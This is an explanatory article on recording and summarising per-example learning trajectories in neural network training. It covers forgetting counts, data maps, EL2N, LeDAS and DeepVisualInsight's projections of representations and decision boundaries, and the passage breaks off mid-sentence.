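# Tracking how each training example is learned: DeepDebugger and related debugging tools

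## What a learning trajectory is and how it is recorded

Some debugging tools for neural networks record how the network treats each training example as training goes on. A programmer can then look up a single photograph and see when the network first classified it correctly, whether the network later got it wrong again, and which other photographs the network was treating as similar at the time. DeepDebugger, an interactive debugger from 2023, uses such records, as do many simpler methods. These tools exist because the usual way to monitor training, a curve of the average error, can look normal while the network never learns some group of examples.

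A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. In a neural network, the output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. An example is one item of training data together with its label, the class that someone assigned to it. The loss measures how far the network's output for an example is from the label. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the label. This loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Gradient descent lowers the loss by taking a small batch of examples, computing the direction in which changing the weights would raise the batch's average loss fastest (the gradient), and moving the weights slightly in the opposite direction. An epoch is one full pass over the dataset, and a checkpoint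 is a copy of the network saved during training.

Most practitioners watch a loss curve that averages over examples. A ten-class classifier that has learned nothing gives each class a probability of 10%, for a loss of about 2.3 per example. Suppose it then learns 97% of the examples, down to a loss of 0.02 each, and stays at 2.3 on the other 3%. The mean falls from 2.3 to about 0.09, which gives little sign that some examples have not been learned.

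Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect this in practice in *When majority rules, minority loses*. They split the total loss into a majority part and a minority part. When the minority is small, its gradient is usually small too, so almost any step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority part. They tested this with ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on a small image dataset with a minority of about 3%. They trained first on the majority alone, then on all the data. The weights needed a further 469 epochs on average to approach the full-data solution, even though it differed from the majority-only solution by only 0.6% of the overall size of the weights. Standard training runs last a few hundred epochs.

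Average accuracy has the same weakness. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that, on four image and text benchmarks, several ways of balancing the classes gave nearly identical average accuracy but substantially different accuracy on the group where the model did worst. If the programmer knows the groups beforehand, a separate curve for each one is enough. When the groups are unknown, as they often are, the natural approach is to record every example separately and look for groups afterwards.

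### Representations, logits and boundaries

A classifier computes intermediate values before its final answer, and a tool can record them. In their paper on *DeepVisualInsight*, a visualisation tool for image classifiers, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) describe the classifier as two functions applied in sequence. The first, f, turns an input into a vector of h numbers, called its representation. In the ResNet-18 they studied, h is 512. The second, g, turns the representation into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction.

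Each example is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and g divides that space into regions, one for each class. The decision boundary is where the two highest-scoring classes nearly tie. Yang and colleagues rescale each point's logits to run from 0 to 1 and count the point as lying on the boundary if the top two then differ by at most δ, which they set to 0.1. During training, changes to f move the points and changes to g move the boundary.

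A related quantity, the margin, takes the label into account. It is the logit of the labelled class minus the highest logit among the other classes. The margin is positive when the prediction matches the label and negative when it does not. A mislabelled example can therefore lie in the region of its true class, far from any boundary, and have a strongly negative margin.

### What a trajectory can contain

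The learning trajectory of an example x is the sequence of values a quantity takes on x at checkpoints θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_T. If the quantity is the loss, the trajectory is L(x; θ₁), …, L(x; θ_T). *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) also uses the change in loss from one checkpoint to the next, L(x; θ_t) − L(x; θ_{t−1}), and the absolute value of that change. It then groups examples whose values change at the same time, on the assumption that they depend on the same newly acquired skill.

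Output values take the fewest resources to record. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz et al., 2020) stores the probability the model assigns to each example's label at the end of every epoch. Under cross-entropy, the loss can be calculated from this probability, and vice versa. Correctness, recorded as 1 or 0, is less detailed. In a two-class problem, an example whose label gets a probability of 51% and one whose label gets 99% both count as 1. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) stores correctness, loss, margin, confidence and predicted class in a single pass over the data, so a later analysis can switch between them without training again.

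Output values such as loss don't show which examples are close together in the model's representation space. Two images with the same loss may have quite different neighbours. Identifying those neighbours requires the representation vectors, which time-travelling visualisations animate.

A tool can also record each example's gradient, which is more directly related to how the weights change. But a gradient has one entry for every weight, so a full gradient history takes a lot of storage. *On-the-Fly Data Augmentation via Gradient-Guided and Sample-Aware Influence Estimation* (2025) describes a training method that avoids storing this history by keeping a running average of an estimate that is easier to compute. Kangaslahti and colleagues compute gradients but keep only their components along a limited set of directions in weight space. For each direction, they multiply the example's gradient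 component by the distance the weights moved in that direction. The product, with a correction for curvature, estimates how much that movement changed the example's loss.

Finally, a trajectory can record the states of layers and single units inside the network. *LensLapse* (2026), a browser tool for language models, shows which token (word or word fragment) the model would predict next from each layer's state alone, at every position in a text. The user can drag a slider to move through the saved checkpoints.

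### Choices that alter the recorded values

Two records of "the loss of every example at every epoch" from the same training run can differ, depending on when the losses were measured. Logging them during training takes little extra compute, because the network already computes an output for each example in the current batch. But the weights change after every batch. With 50,000 examples in batches of 128, an epoch contains 391 updates, so the last batch's losses are computed with weights that have been updated 390 more times than those used for the first batch. A difference between two examples may then reflect only the order in which they were processed.

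In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted forgetting events, in which an example goes from correct to incorrect. They found that checking the whole dataset after every update would be "prohibitively expensive", so they checked each example only when it came up in a batch. Their counts are lower bounds because an example can be forgotten and relearned between two appearances.

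The alternative is to stop at a checkpoint and run all examples through the same weights, as Daga and Ramu do after every epoch. This makes the examples comparable. As a rule of thumb, computing outputs takes about a third of the computation of a full training step, so re-evaluating all examples after each epoch adds roughly a third to the total.

Re-evaluating examples requires a choice between training and evaluation mode, because some layers behave differently in each. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, rescales activations by their mean and variance, which it takes from the current batch in training and from a stored running average in evaluation. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) describes a reproduction study in which three training runs seemed not to converge because a batch-normalisation layer had inflated the logged validation loss by a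 factor of up to 300. The training loss had been flat or falling throughout, but the stored variance was far below the true scale of the activations while the weights were still changing. Singh used a single random seed and trained a model to predict its environment, not a classifier, but the mechanism is not specific to that task. Computing the loss of one batch in both modes is a quick way to check for the problem.

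Random augmentation also adds variation, because most image training flips, crops or recolours each picture at random every time it appears. A value logged during training then reflects changes in both the network and the picture. This matters less if the values are later averaged. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, log logits during ordinary training with flips and crops switched on, and average each example's margin over the epochs. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with 40% of the labels made wrong. Removing the examples that their method flagged cut test error from 43% to 12% with augmentation and from 51% to 20% without it, so the average is evidently still useful despite the added variation. Single values are less dependable, since the margins of one clean and one mislabelled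 image crossed several times during training. It is therefore better to switch augmentation off when recording values that will be read epoch by epoch, as Daga and Ramu do.

Trajectories are usually recorded once per epoch, though *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) describes a pass over all 60,000 training examples every half epoch. More frequent recording is attractive when training runs are short. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained their text classifiers for only five or six epochs, which leaves five or six points per trajectory. They suggest recording every few steps as an alternative, but warn that the first steps should be discarded because optimisation has not yet settled.

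Sparse recording misses short-lived events. Daga and Ramu estimate that, among examples their networks forgot at least once, a misclassified example has a 47% to 70% chance per epoch of becoming correct again. A typical lapse therefore lasts about one and a half to two epochs, so recording every fifth epoch would miss most of them. Sparse recording is fine for slow trends. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) uses 29 of the 154 checkpoints available for each size of Pythia, a family of openly released language models. The checkpoints are spaced roughly logarithmically, with more of them near the start of training.

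Each example also needs a permanent identifier, because training code shuffles the data and a new random seed may change which examples are in the training set. Daga and Ramu match images across runs by identity, because matching by array position would compare unrelated images.

### What the recordings cost to store

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Take a ResNet-18 with its 512-dimensional representation, train it for 200 epochs, record once per epoch, and store each number in 4 bytes. The representations come to

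50,000 × 512 × 200 × 4 bytes = 20.48 billion bytes, or about 20.5 GB.

Storing one loss value per example per epoch takes 40 MB for 50,000 examples, 200 epochs and 4 bytes per value. Storage for the other quantities can be calculated the same way, assuming the network has about 11 million weights.

| Recorded for each example at each epoch | Numbers stored | Total over 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1 | 40 MB |
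| Logits for ten classes | 10 | 400 MB |
| Representation | 512 | 20.5 GB |
| Full gradient | about 11 million | about 440 TB |

Losses and logits take up so little space that they are almost always worth keeping. Representations fit on an ordinary disk at this scale, but their total size grows in proportion to the number of examples, and a dataset of a million images would need about 410 GB. Full gradients are far too large to store. The 200 checkpoints take only about 9 GB, less than half the space of the representations. A programmer who saves them can later recompute any row of the table for a few chosen examples, using computing time instead of disk space.

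### Language models and fixed probe sets

All of this assumes that training goes over the same examples many times, which the pretraining of a large language model mostly does not do. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) compares image classifiers that pass over CIFAR-10 fifty times with Pythia models that go through their text once. When a passage appears only once, logging during training records a single value for it, which is not enough to form a trajectory. Re-evaluating the whole corpus at every checkpoint is impractical. By the rule of thumb above, each re-evaluation takes about a third of the compute of the entire training run, so 150 of them would take about fifty times as much compute as the training.

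A practical way to record learning trajectories is to use a probe set, a fixed collection of examples evaluated at every checkpoint. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and recorded the loss of each token in a fixed validation set. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss of an individual token typically stayed flat, dropped within a short interval and then levelled off. The drop came at different times for different tokens, and for some it never came. In language models too, then, the average loss doesn't show when or whether individual tokens are learned. A probe set can also contain examples with known properties. *Metadata Archaeology* (2022) tracks curated groups of such images through training and uses their trajectories to infer the properties of other examples.

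What a probe set measures depends on whether the model trains on its examples. *Loss Knows Best* (2026), on finding annotation errors in videos, points out that held-out examples never update the model, so their trajectories show how well each successive checkpoint agrees with the labels, not how the model learns or memorises the examples. Wang and colleagues' tokens are also held out, so a "learned" token is one the model has become able to predict from what it learned on other data.

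Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, usually makes several passes over the data, so ordinary trajectories are possible again. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, the loss fell steadily on examples that human annotators labeled consistently, stayed level on ambiguous ones, and rose on those the annotators disagreed about most.

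### The questions behind the recordings

People usually record learning trajectories to find out whether training is converging, which of their data are faulty, or why a model failed. The mean loss can be a misleading sign of convergence, because it can level off while individual examples keep switching between right and wrong, or while a small group still needs hundreds more epochs of training.

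Learning trajectories are a promising way to find faulty data because a wrong label can affect training even when the final loss shows no sign of it. Pleiss and colleagues give the example of a bird labelled as a dog. Updates from that image push the network towards "dog", while updates from correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird", and the logits reflect this conflict for much of training. A large network can eventually memorise the wrong label, and its final loss on the image may then be no different from its loss on other images.

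Finding out why a model failed is harder. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* gives the example of a bump in a language model's loss curve, which can be caused by a batch of gibberish or by the development of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Per-example records narrow the search by showing which examples got worse at the bump. Someone still has to test the explanation, for instance by training again without the suspect batch.

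## Summarising a trajectory in a few numbers

A 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 yields 50,000 loss trajectories of 200 values each, too many to read. Most tools reduce each trajectory to one or two numbers and sort the examples by them. Researchers devised several of the best-known summaries for data pruning, which means removing examples that a network doesn't need. Much of the evidence about these summaries therefore comes from removing part of a dataset, training a new network on the rest and measuring its test accuracy.

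Three invented trajectories show how the summaries differ. In a two-class problem, a network gives these probabilities to each example's label:

| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, easy | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| B, unstable | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| C, mislabelled | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

With two classes, the prediction matches the label when the label's probability is above 0.5. The network gets A right throughout and switches back and forth on B. It disagrees with C's wrong label until the last epoch, when it memorises that label.

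### Forgetting events

An example's number of forgetting events is the number of epochs t at which it goes from correct (a_{t−1} = 1) to incorrect (a_t = 0). Example A has none, and example B has two, at epochs 3 and 5. Toneva and colleagues call an example unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong afterwards. When they rank examples, they treat those the network never learns as forgotten infinitely often.

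They suspected that unforgettable examples add little, because the network can learn what it needs from the others. To check, they took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that a network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, and alternated training between the two groups every 20 epochs. Accuracy on the never-forgotten images fell only slightly while the network trained on the other group, but accuracy on the forgotten images fell much more while it trained on the never-forgotten ones.

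They then removed images in order, least forgotten first, and retrained from scratch. They could remove 30% of CIFAR-10 and get accuracy comparable to training on the full dataset. When they removed 35%, accuracy fell by less than 0.2%. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, they could remove 80%. Removing images at random quickly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. A ranking from ResNet-18, which took two hours to train, also worked for a larger network that took eight.

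Some forgetting happens by chance. When Toneva and colleagues replaced the real weight updates with shuffled ones of similar size, examples were still forgotten up to twice, though usually less than once. A count of one or two over a long run is therefore weak evidence that an example is difficult.

C has no forgetting events, like A, so it is unforgettable by the definition above. If the recording had stopped an epoch earlier, C would have counted as never learned and been ranked at the opposite end. Long runs mostly avoid this problem. Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels and found that none of the mislabelled images was unforgettable and the most forgotten images were mislabelled. But in a fine-tuning run of five or six epochs, the network may memorise a wrong label near the end, with too few epochs left to forget it.

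### Confidence and variability

Dataset cartography uses the probabilities themselves. If p_e is the probability of the label at epoch e, and there are E epochs, then

confidence: μ = (1/E) Σ p_e

variability: σ = √[(1/E) Σ (p_e − μ)²]

Confidence is the mean of the trajectory, and variability is its standard deviation. Swayamdipta and colleagues plot every example by these two values on what they call a data map. Examples with high confidence and low variability are "easy to learn", those with low confidence and low variability are "hard to learn", and those with high variability are "ambiguous". They also measure correctness, the fraction of epochs in which the model predicts the example correctly.

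A has confidence 0.84 and variability 0.14, B has 0.53 and 0.19, and C has 0.28 and 0.30. C is therefore the most ambiguous of the three, although the network gave its label a low probability for four epochs. Over those four epochs, C's confidence is 0.13 and its variability is 0.10, the lowest of the three, so it counts as hard to learn. Memorisation in the fifth epoch tripled its variability. Anyone who uses a data map to find suspect labels should compute it before the network starts to memorise them.

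The two axes are also not independent. A probability with mean μ cannot have a standard deviation above √[μ(1 − μ)], so an example with confidence 0.97 has a variability of at most 0.17. This limit explains part of the familiar shape of these maps, with stable examples at the top and variable ones in the middle.

Swayamdipta and colleagues used the map to select training data. On WinoGrande, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, a model trained on only the most ambiguous 33% nearly matched a model trained on everything when tested on questions from the same source, and beat it on questions from elsewhere. They made the same selection on three datasets of sentence pairs, SNLI, MultiNLI and QNLI. Training failed when they selected only the most ambiguous 17% or less. *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2023) restates their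 conclusions that ambiguous examples contribute most to performance on unfamiliar data, easy ones help optimisation, and hard ones are often labelling errors.

*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) uses these maps to compare datasets written by language models with human-made ones. For sentiment classification and part-of-speech tagging, data from Gemma 27B gave regions similar to those of human-made data. But its data contained no hard-to-learn examples for an emotion task in which a text can have several labels, and no easy ones for grammatical parsing. Datasets that differ in this way could still give similar average accuracy.

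*Hidden Cartographer* (2026) adapts the two measures to instruction tuning, in which a language model learns from requests paired with answers. It calculates the probabilities over the answer's tokens only. Its score combines confidence and variability, with a penalty for examples far from the median on these measures. This differs from selecting the most ambiguous examples, some of which, like C, are ambiguous only because the model memorised a bad label.

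### GraNd and EL2N: scores from early in training

Forgetting counts and data maps normally draw on a whole training run. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked for scores that work after only a few epochs. Their GraNd score (for "gradient normed") is the length of an example's loss gradient, averaged over training runs with different starting weights:

GraNd_t(x, y) = E ‖∇_θ L(x; θ_t)‖

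In a single update, the weights move by the learning rate times the sum of the gradients in the batch, so removing one example removes its gradient from that sum. This changes how fast any other example's loss falls by at most a constant times the length of the removed gradient, and the constant is the same whichever example is removed. GraNd therefore ranks examples by an upper limit on their effect at that moment. An example with a long gradient can still have a small effect, because gradients from different examples can cancel.

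Computing these gradients is expensive. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) describes an extra forward and backward pass per example for every epoch scored. EL2N ("error L2 norm") avoids this by using only the predicted probabilities p and a vector y that has 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others:

EL2N_t(x, y) = E ‖p_t(x) − y‖

The connection comes from the chain rule. An example's gradient is the sum, over classes, of each class's error, p minus y, times the gradient of its logit. If the logit gradients are roughly perpendicular and equally long, the length of the example's gradient is proportional to the length of the error vector. Paul and colleagues found the approximation accurate after a few epochs.

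With two classes, EL2N for a single run is √2(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. At epoch 2 it is 0.28 for A, 0.42 for B and 1.30 for C. C has the highest score at each of the first four epochs, so EL2N picks out the mislabelled example that the forgetting count misses. However, pruning by EL2N keeps the examples with high scores, so it would remove C last.

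Paul and colleagues averaged scores over ten runs, removed the lowest-scoring images and retrained. With EL2N they could remove half of CIFAR-10 with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and fewer images of each, they could remove a quarter while losing no more than about 1% in accuracy. Scores from a single network worked less well. But ten runs of 20 epochs take as much compute as one full run of 200, so averaged scores save compute overall only if several later networks use them.

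Their own experiments also showed that the highest-scoring examples are not the most useful ones. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by score and trained on a sliding window containing 40% of them. Accuracy rose as the window moved towards higher scores, then dropped when the window reached the top. The best window left out the 500 or so highest-scoring images, and more when 10% of the labels were random.

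The 2021 paper reported that GraNd scores computed before any training could already select good data, but this turned out to be wrong. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, found that GraNd before training did no better than random selection and mostly tracked how large an image's pixel values were. The original result came from a bug in the software that loaded checkpoints. The code treated step 0 as if no step had been given and returned the latest checkpoint, so the "untrained" scores came from trained networks. Paul and colleagues corrected their paper. Kirsch did reproduce the EL2N results at epoch 20, and found that GraNd at that epoch performs about as well.

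### How the scores fared in later tests

Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, tested forgetting counts and EL2N at pruning levels from nothing removed to almost everything. They could remove about 40% of their CIFAR-10 training set and 90% of MNIST with negligible loss of accuracy. But at those levels, using the scores improved accuracy over random removal by only about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and less on MNIST, which suggests that most of the original success came from redundancy in the datasets.

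Random selection did better than either score when nearly all the examples were removed. Keeping the examples ranked least important also worked better than keeping those ranked most important. An easy image can be removed without much loss while hundreds like it remain, but a dataset with no easy images lacks the typical members of a class. An example's value depends on what else is in the dataset, and a score calculated once from the full dataset cannot reflect this.

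Wrong labels caused a more serious failure. With 30% of the labels wrong, accuracy collapsed as Freese and Theunissen removed the lowest-ranked examples first, because mislabelled examples tended to rank at the top. If every mislabelled example ranked above every correct one, removing the lower half would leave a training set with 60% of its labels wrong. Removing the highest-ranked examples first fixed the problem. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, EL2N used in this reversed order did about as well as a ranking made with knowledge of which labels were wrong. But their label errors were random, and real ones often follow a pattern, such as confusion between two similar classes.

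The scores also do worse on larger datasets. Sorscher (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, compared ten pruning measures on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. Most of the measures that had done well elsewhere scaled poorly to it, and the best ones needed a lot of computation. *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (2025) reports that dynamic uncertainty, a newer score based on how much predictions vary during training, does worse than random selection when more than half the data is removed.

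A score can also be used to show some examples more often without removing any. Daga and Ramu tried this while fine-tuning image classifiers, with schedules that favoured easy, hard or quickly forgotten images. None of their 48 comparisons with uniform sampling showed a significant difference. With three training runs per schedule, they could detect only differences of about four percentage points or more, so a smaller benefit is still possible.

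### Hardness, progress and deterioration

The scores described so far either treat all epochs alike or use only one early stage. In *Beyond Sample Hardness*, Gan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also consider the direction in which an example's loss is moving. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they found images with similar losses at epoch 60 whose losses later fell, fluctuated or rose. A method that uses only the current loss would treat these images alike.

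Their method, LeDAS, chooses a new subset of the data in each round of training. Let ℓ_t be an example's loss in round t and Δℓ_t = ℓ_t − ℓ_{t−1} its latest change. Both are noisy, so LeDAS smooths them with running averages that give older values less and less weight:

ℓ̄_t = β_ℓ ℓ̄_{t−1} + (1 − β_ℓ) ℓ_t

Δ̄_t = β_Δ Δ̄_{t−1} + (1 − β_Δ) Δℓ_t

Three measures follow from these averages:

- hardness: H_t = ℓ̄_t
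- progress: P_t = −Δ̄_t
- deterioration: D_t = max(Δ̄_t, 0)

Deterioration is progress with the sign reversed and negative values set to zero, so it adds no new information. It is included so it can have its own weight, which lets the method favour either examples whose loss is rising or examples whose loss is falling. With progress alone, examples whose loss is rising would always score lower.

LeDAS rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1 across the dataset and adds them with weights that sum to one:

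s_t = w_P P̃_t + w_H H̃_t + w_D D̃_t

The weights change during training. A small network receives the average representation of the dataset and outputs a probability distribution, from which LeDAS draws the weights. After each round, the network receives a reward equal to the relative drop in average loss over all training examples, and it is trained to increase this reward. In the Tiny-ImageNet runs, weight gradually shifted from hardness to the other two measures.

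The last step raises the scores of examples that LeDAS hasn't selected recently. If LeDAS last selected an example ν rounds ago, it multiplies the example's score by 1 + λ(1 − e^{−ν/τ}). This factor grows with ν towards a limit of 1 + λ, and a larger τ makes it grow more slowly. LeDAS then trains on the K examples with the highest scores, where K is a fixed share of the dataset, and repeats the process.

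Gan and colleagues compared it with 17 other methods. These are some of their accuracies, in percent, with half the data selected:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 95.6 | 78.2 | 45.0 |
| Fixed random half | 92.3 | 72.1 | 37.2 |
| Half with most forgetting events | 94.1 | 73.1 | 33.0 |
| Half with highest GraNd | 94.6 | 71.4 | 36.3 |
| Half with highest EL2N | 95.0 | 72.1 | 37.1 |
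| New random half each epoch | 94.5 | 75.3 | 42.8 |
| LeDAS | 95.6 | 79.4 | 49.1 |

The three older scores clearly beat a fixed random half on CIFAR-10, but none does on Tiny-ImageNet. On the two harder datasets, drawing a new random half each epoch beats all three by at least two points. A large part of LeDAS's advantage over the older scores therefore comes from changing the subset, which lets the network see far more than half the images over the run. Using "half the data" here halves the work per epoch, but it does not mean the other half was useless.

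Still, LeDAS beats the new random half by 1.1, 4.1 and 6.3 points. The reason is less clear, because each of its three measures alone does almost as well as the combination. On Tiny-ImageNet at 50%, hardness alone reached 48.0%, progress 48.2% and deterioration 49.0%, against 49.1% for the combination. At 30%, hardness alone reached 45.8% and the combination 45.9%. Gaps this small could be differences between random seeds, so the experiments are much stronger evidence for repeated selection by loss than for the claim that direction adds something to hardness.

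On ImageNet, with 60% of the images in each round, LeDAS reached 76.7% accuracy against 76.4% for full training, and used 84.9 GPU hours instead of 140. Gan and colleagues report that selection took 0.114 hours, which is surprisingly little, since by the rule of thumb given earlier, re-evaluating every image after each epoch would add several hours to a full 17.5-hour run. They also fine-tuned two language models on mathematics problems. With half the data per round, the larger model's score on one competition test rose from 82.5% to 85.0%, a gain of one problem out of 40. Both versions trained for the same number of steps, so this experiment was not about saving computation.

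### What each summary leaves out

Mean and standard deviation do not depend on the order of the values. If C's trajectory ran backwards, from 0.85 down to 0.05, it would describe an example that the network learned at once and then forgot, but its place on a data map would be the same. The table adds this reversed trajectory to the three examples. For LeDAS, both smoothing constants are 0.5, and the averages start from the first loss and a change of zero.

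| Summary | A | B | C | C reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Variability | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Forgetting events | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EL2N at epoch 2 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 1.30 | 0.99 |
| Hardness at epoch 5 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 1.02 | 2.50 |
| Progress at epoch 5 | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0.85 | −0.49 |
| Deterioration at epoch 5 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.49 |

The order of epochs affects a forgetting count only by changing how many times the network switches from right to wrong. The count does not record when those switches happened or how wrong the network was. EL2N leaves out everything after the epoch at which it is measured. The LeDAS measures do distinguish C from its reverse, but they gradually lose the early part of the trajectory, where mislabelled examples stand out most.

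C also has by far the highest progress at epoch 5, because the network is memorising its wrong label. With equal weights on the three measures, LeDAS would rank C first among A, B and C. The reward does not discourage this, since it rises whenever the network fits a label, right or wrong. When Gan and colleagues tested LeDAS on Tiny-ImageNet with 20% noise, they added a fourth measure of how well each picture matches the text of its label. This version reached 45.6% when selecting 30% of the images, against 36.1% for a new random subset each epoch. The result is good, but it does not show that the three loss measures can handle wrong labels on their own. Methods designed to handle them, such as the average margin used by Pleiss and colleagues, treat persistent disagreement between the network and a label as a sign that the label may be wrong.

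A summary can also suggest a pattern that the data do not have. Daga and Ramu fitted a forgetting curve from research on human memory, e^{−λt}, to each image's record of right and wrong predictions, so that λ would measure how quickly the network forgot the image. The curve can only fall, so it suits images that the network learns and then forgets permanently, but only 0.1% to 0.8% of images behaved that way. Most were never forgotten, and nearly all the rest were forgotten and relearned, like B. The fit looked good only when they counted the never-forgotten images as perfect fits, which gave an R² (the share of variation that the curve explains) of 0.52 to 0.77. Among images forgotten at least once, R² was zero or slightly negative, which means the curve predicted no better than each image's own average.

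With more than two classes, the label's probability also doesn't show how the remaining probability is distributed. Suppose a ten-class network gives the label 10%. If the other 90% is all on one class, EL2N is 1.27. If it is spread evenly over the other nine, EL2N is 0.95. Confidence is 10% in both cases, although the first network strongly favours a different class and the second favours none. Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, use this distinction to weight examples during training instead of removing them. They compare the label's probability with the highest probability of any class. An example is easy if the two are equal and high, hard if the highest is high and belongs to another class, and moderate if the highest is low. Three adjustable numbers set the weight of each kind, and the method updates them on validation data after every batch. No weight ever reaches zero,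 so even an example like C keeps some effect. Moturu and colleagues report higher accuracy across a range of image datasets, especially when many labels are wrong.

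## Drawing one epoch: projecting representations and decision boundaries

The network's representations show which examples it treats as similar, which the summaries above do not. Each representation is a list of 512 numbers, too long to interpret by eye. DeepVisualInsight (DVI), one of the visualisers that DeepDebugger runs on, projects these lists onto a two-dimensional picture. For each checkpoint, it draws a dot for every example and a coloured region for every class.

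If the data had only two dimensions, one could run the classifier at every position on the page and colour the position by the predicted class, as Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019) explain in *DeepView*. In 512 dimensions, ten positions per axis would give 10⁵¹² combinations. DeepView therefore projects the examples onto the page, lays a fine grid over it, maps each grid point back to the high-dimensional space and runs the classifier only on the resulting points. DVI does the same, but starts from the network's representations instead of the images themselves.

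### Dots, regions and how to read them

DVI takes a sequence of checkpoints and the dataset as input. For each checkpoint it trains a visualisation model made of two small networks. The encoder, φ, turns a representation into two coordinates, and the decoder, ψ, turns two coordinates back into a representation. For a ResNet-18, each network has four hidden layers of 256 units.

DVI places the dot for an example s at φ(f(s)), the projection of its representation f(s). The dot's colour shows the example's label. To colour the background at a position y, DVI decodes y into a representation ψ(y), passes this to the classifier's final part g, and uses the colour of the highest-scoring class. Paler shades mean lower confidence, and white marks the decision boundary.

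Yang and colleagues give the example of a red dot (labelled as a cat) in a brown region (classified as a dog). The plot does not show whether the label or the classification is wrong.

The picture can also show the wrong class for an example. The colour behind a dot is the prediction for the decoded vector, g(ψ(φ(x))), while the network's real prediction is g(x). Two coordinates cannot hold everything in 512 numbers, so the decoded vector differs from the original, sometimes by enough to change the class. Two examples drawn at the same position share a background colour even if the network puts them in different classes. Checking the recorded prediction shows whether a dot in the wrong region is really misclassified.

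### Four properties of a good picture

Yang and colleagues set out four requirements for any visualisation of this kind.

**Neighbour preservation.** Let N_k(x_i) be the k examples nearest to example i in representation space, and N_k(y_i) the k nearest dots in the picture. The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

nn(k) = (1/N) Σ_i |N_k(x_i) ∩ N_k(y_i)| / k

If 6 of an example's 15 nearest neighbours are also among its 15 nearest dots, the example scores 0.4.

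**Boundary-distance preservation.** This score has the same form, but the neighbours are points on the decision boundary:

boundary(k) = (1/N) Σ_i |N_k^b(x_i) ∩ N_k^b(y_i)| / k

Despite its name, it compares which boundary points are nearest, not how far away they are. Doubling every dot's distance from the boundary in the picture could therefore leave the score unchanged.

**Inverse projection.** Encoding a representation and then decoding it should return something close to the original. For a set H of representations, the error is

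rec = (1/|H|) Σ_h ‖h − ψ(φ(h))‖²

The decoder must also give sensible results for positions without a dot, which make up most of the background. This is harder to test because, as *Evaluating Autoencoders for Parametric and Invertible Multidimensional Projections* (2025) notes, many such positions have no ground truth. The paper therefore measures how abruptly the decoded vectors change from one position to the next.

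**Temporal continuity.** An example that keeps its neighbours from one epoch to the next should stay in roughly the same place. Let S_i be the share of its k nearest neighbours in representation space that example i keeps between epochs t and t+1. Then

temporal(k) = corr(S_i, ‖φ^t(x_i^t) − φ^{t+1}(x_i^{t+1})‖)

This is the correlation between the share of neighbours kept and the distance the dot moves. Values closer to −1 are better.

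According to Yang and colleagues, the widely used projection methods t-SNE and UMAP are designed only for neighbour preservation, and DeepView is designed only for neighbour preservation and inverse projection.

### Finding points on the boundary

The dataset contains few examples that lie exactly on a decision boundary, so DVI makes some. It takes two images that the network puts in different classes and blends them pixel by pixel:

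s_b = λ s_i + (1 − λ) s_j

At λ = 0 the blend is the second image, say a dog. As λ rises, the blend contains more of the first image, a cat, and at some point the network's prediction usually changes. DVI finds this point by binary search. It checks which side of the boundary a blend is on and halves the remaining interval of λ, repeating until the top two classes nearly tie. If the boundary zone takes up a thousandth of the line between the two images, the search takes about ten runs of the classifier. Adversarial methods such as DeepFool, which alter an image until its class changes, need much more searching.

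DVI caps λ at 0.4, so that one image always makes up at least 60% of the blend and the result still looks fairly natural. The search fails for pairs of images with no boundary in that range.

Some pairs of classes are much easier to blend successfully than others. To avoid taking all its points from the easy pairs, DVI chooses classes C_i and C_j with a probability that depends on two quantities:

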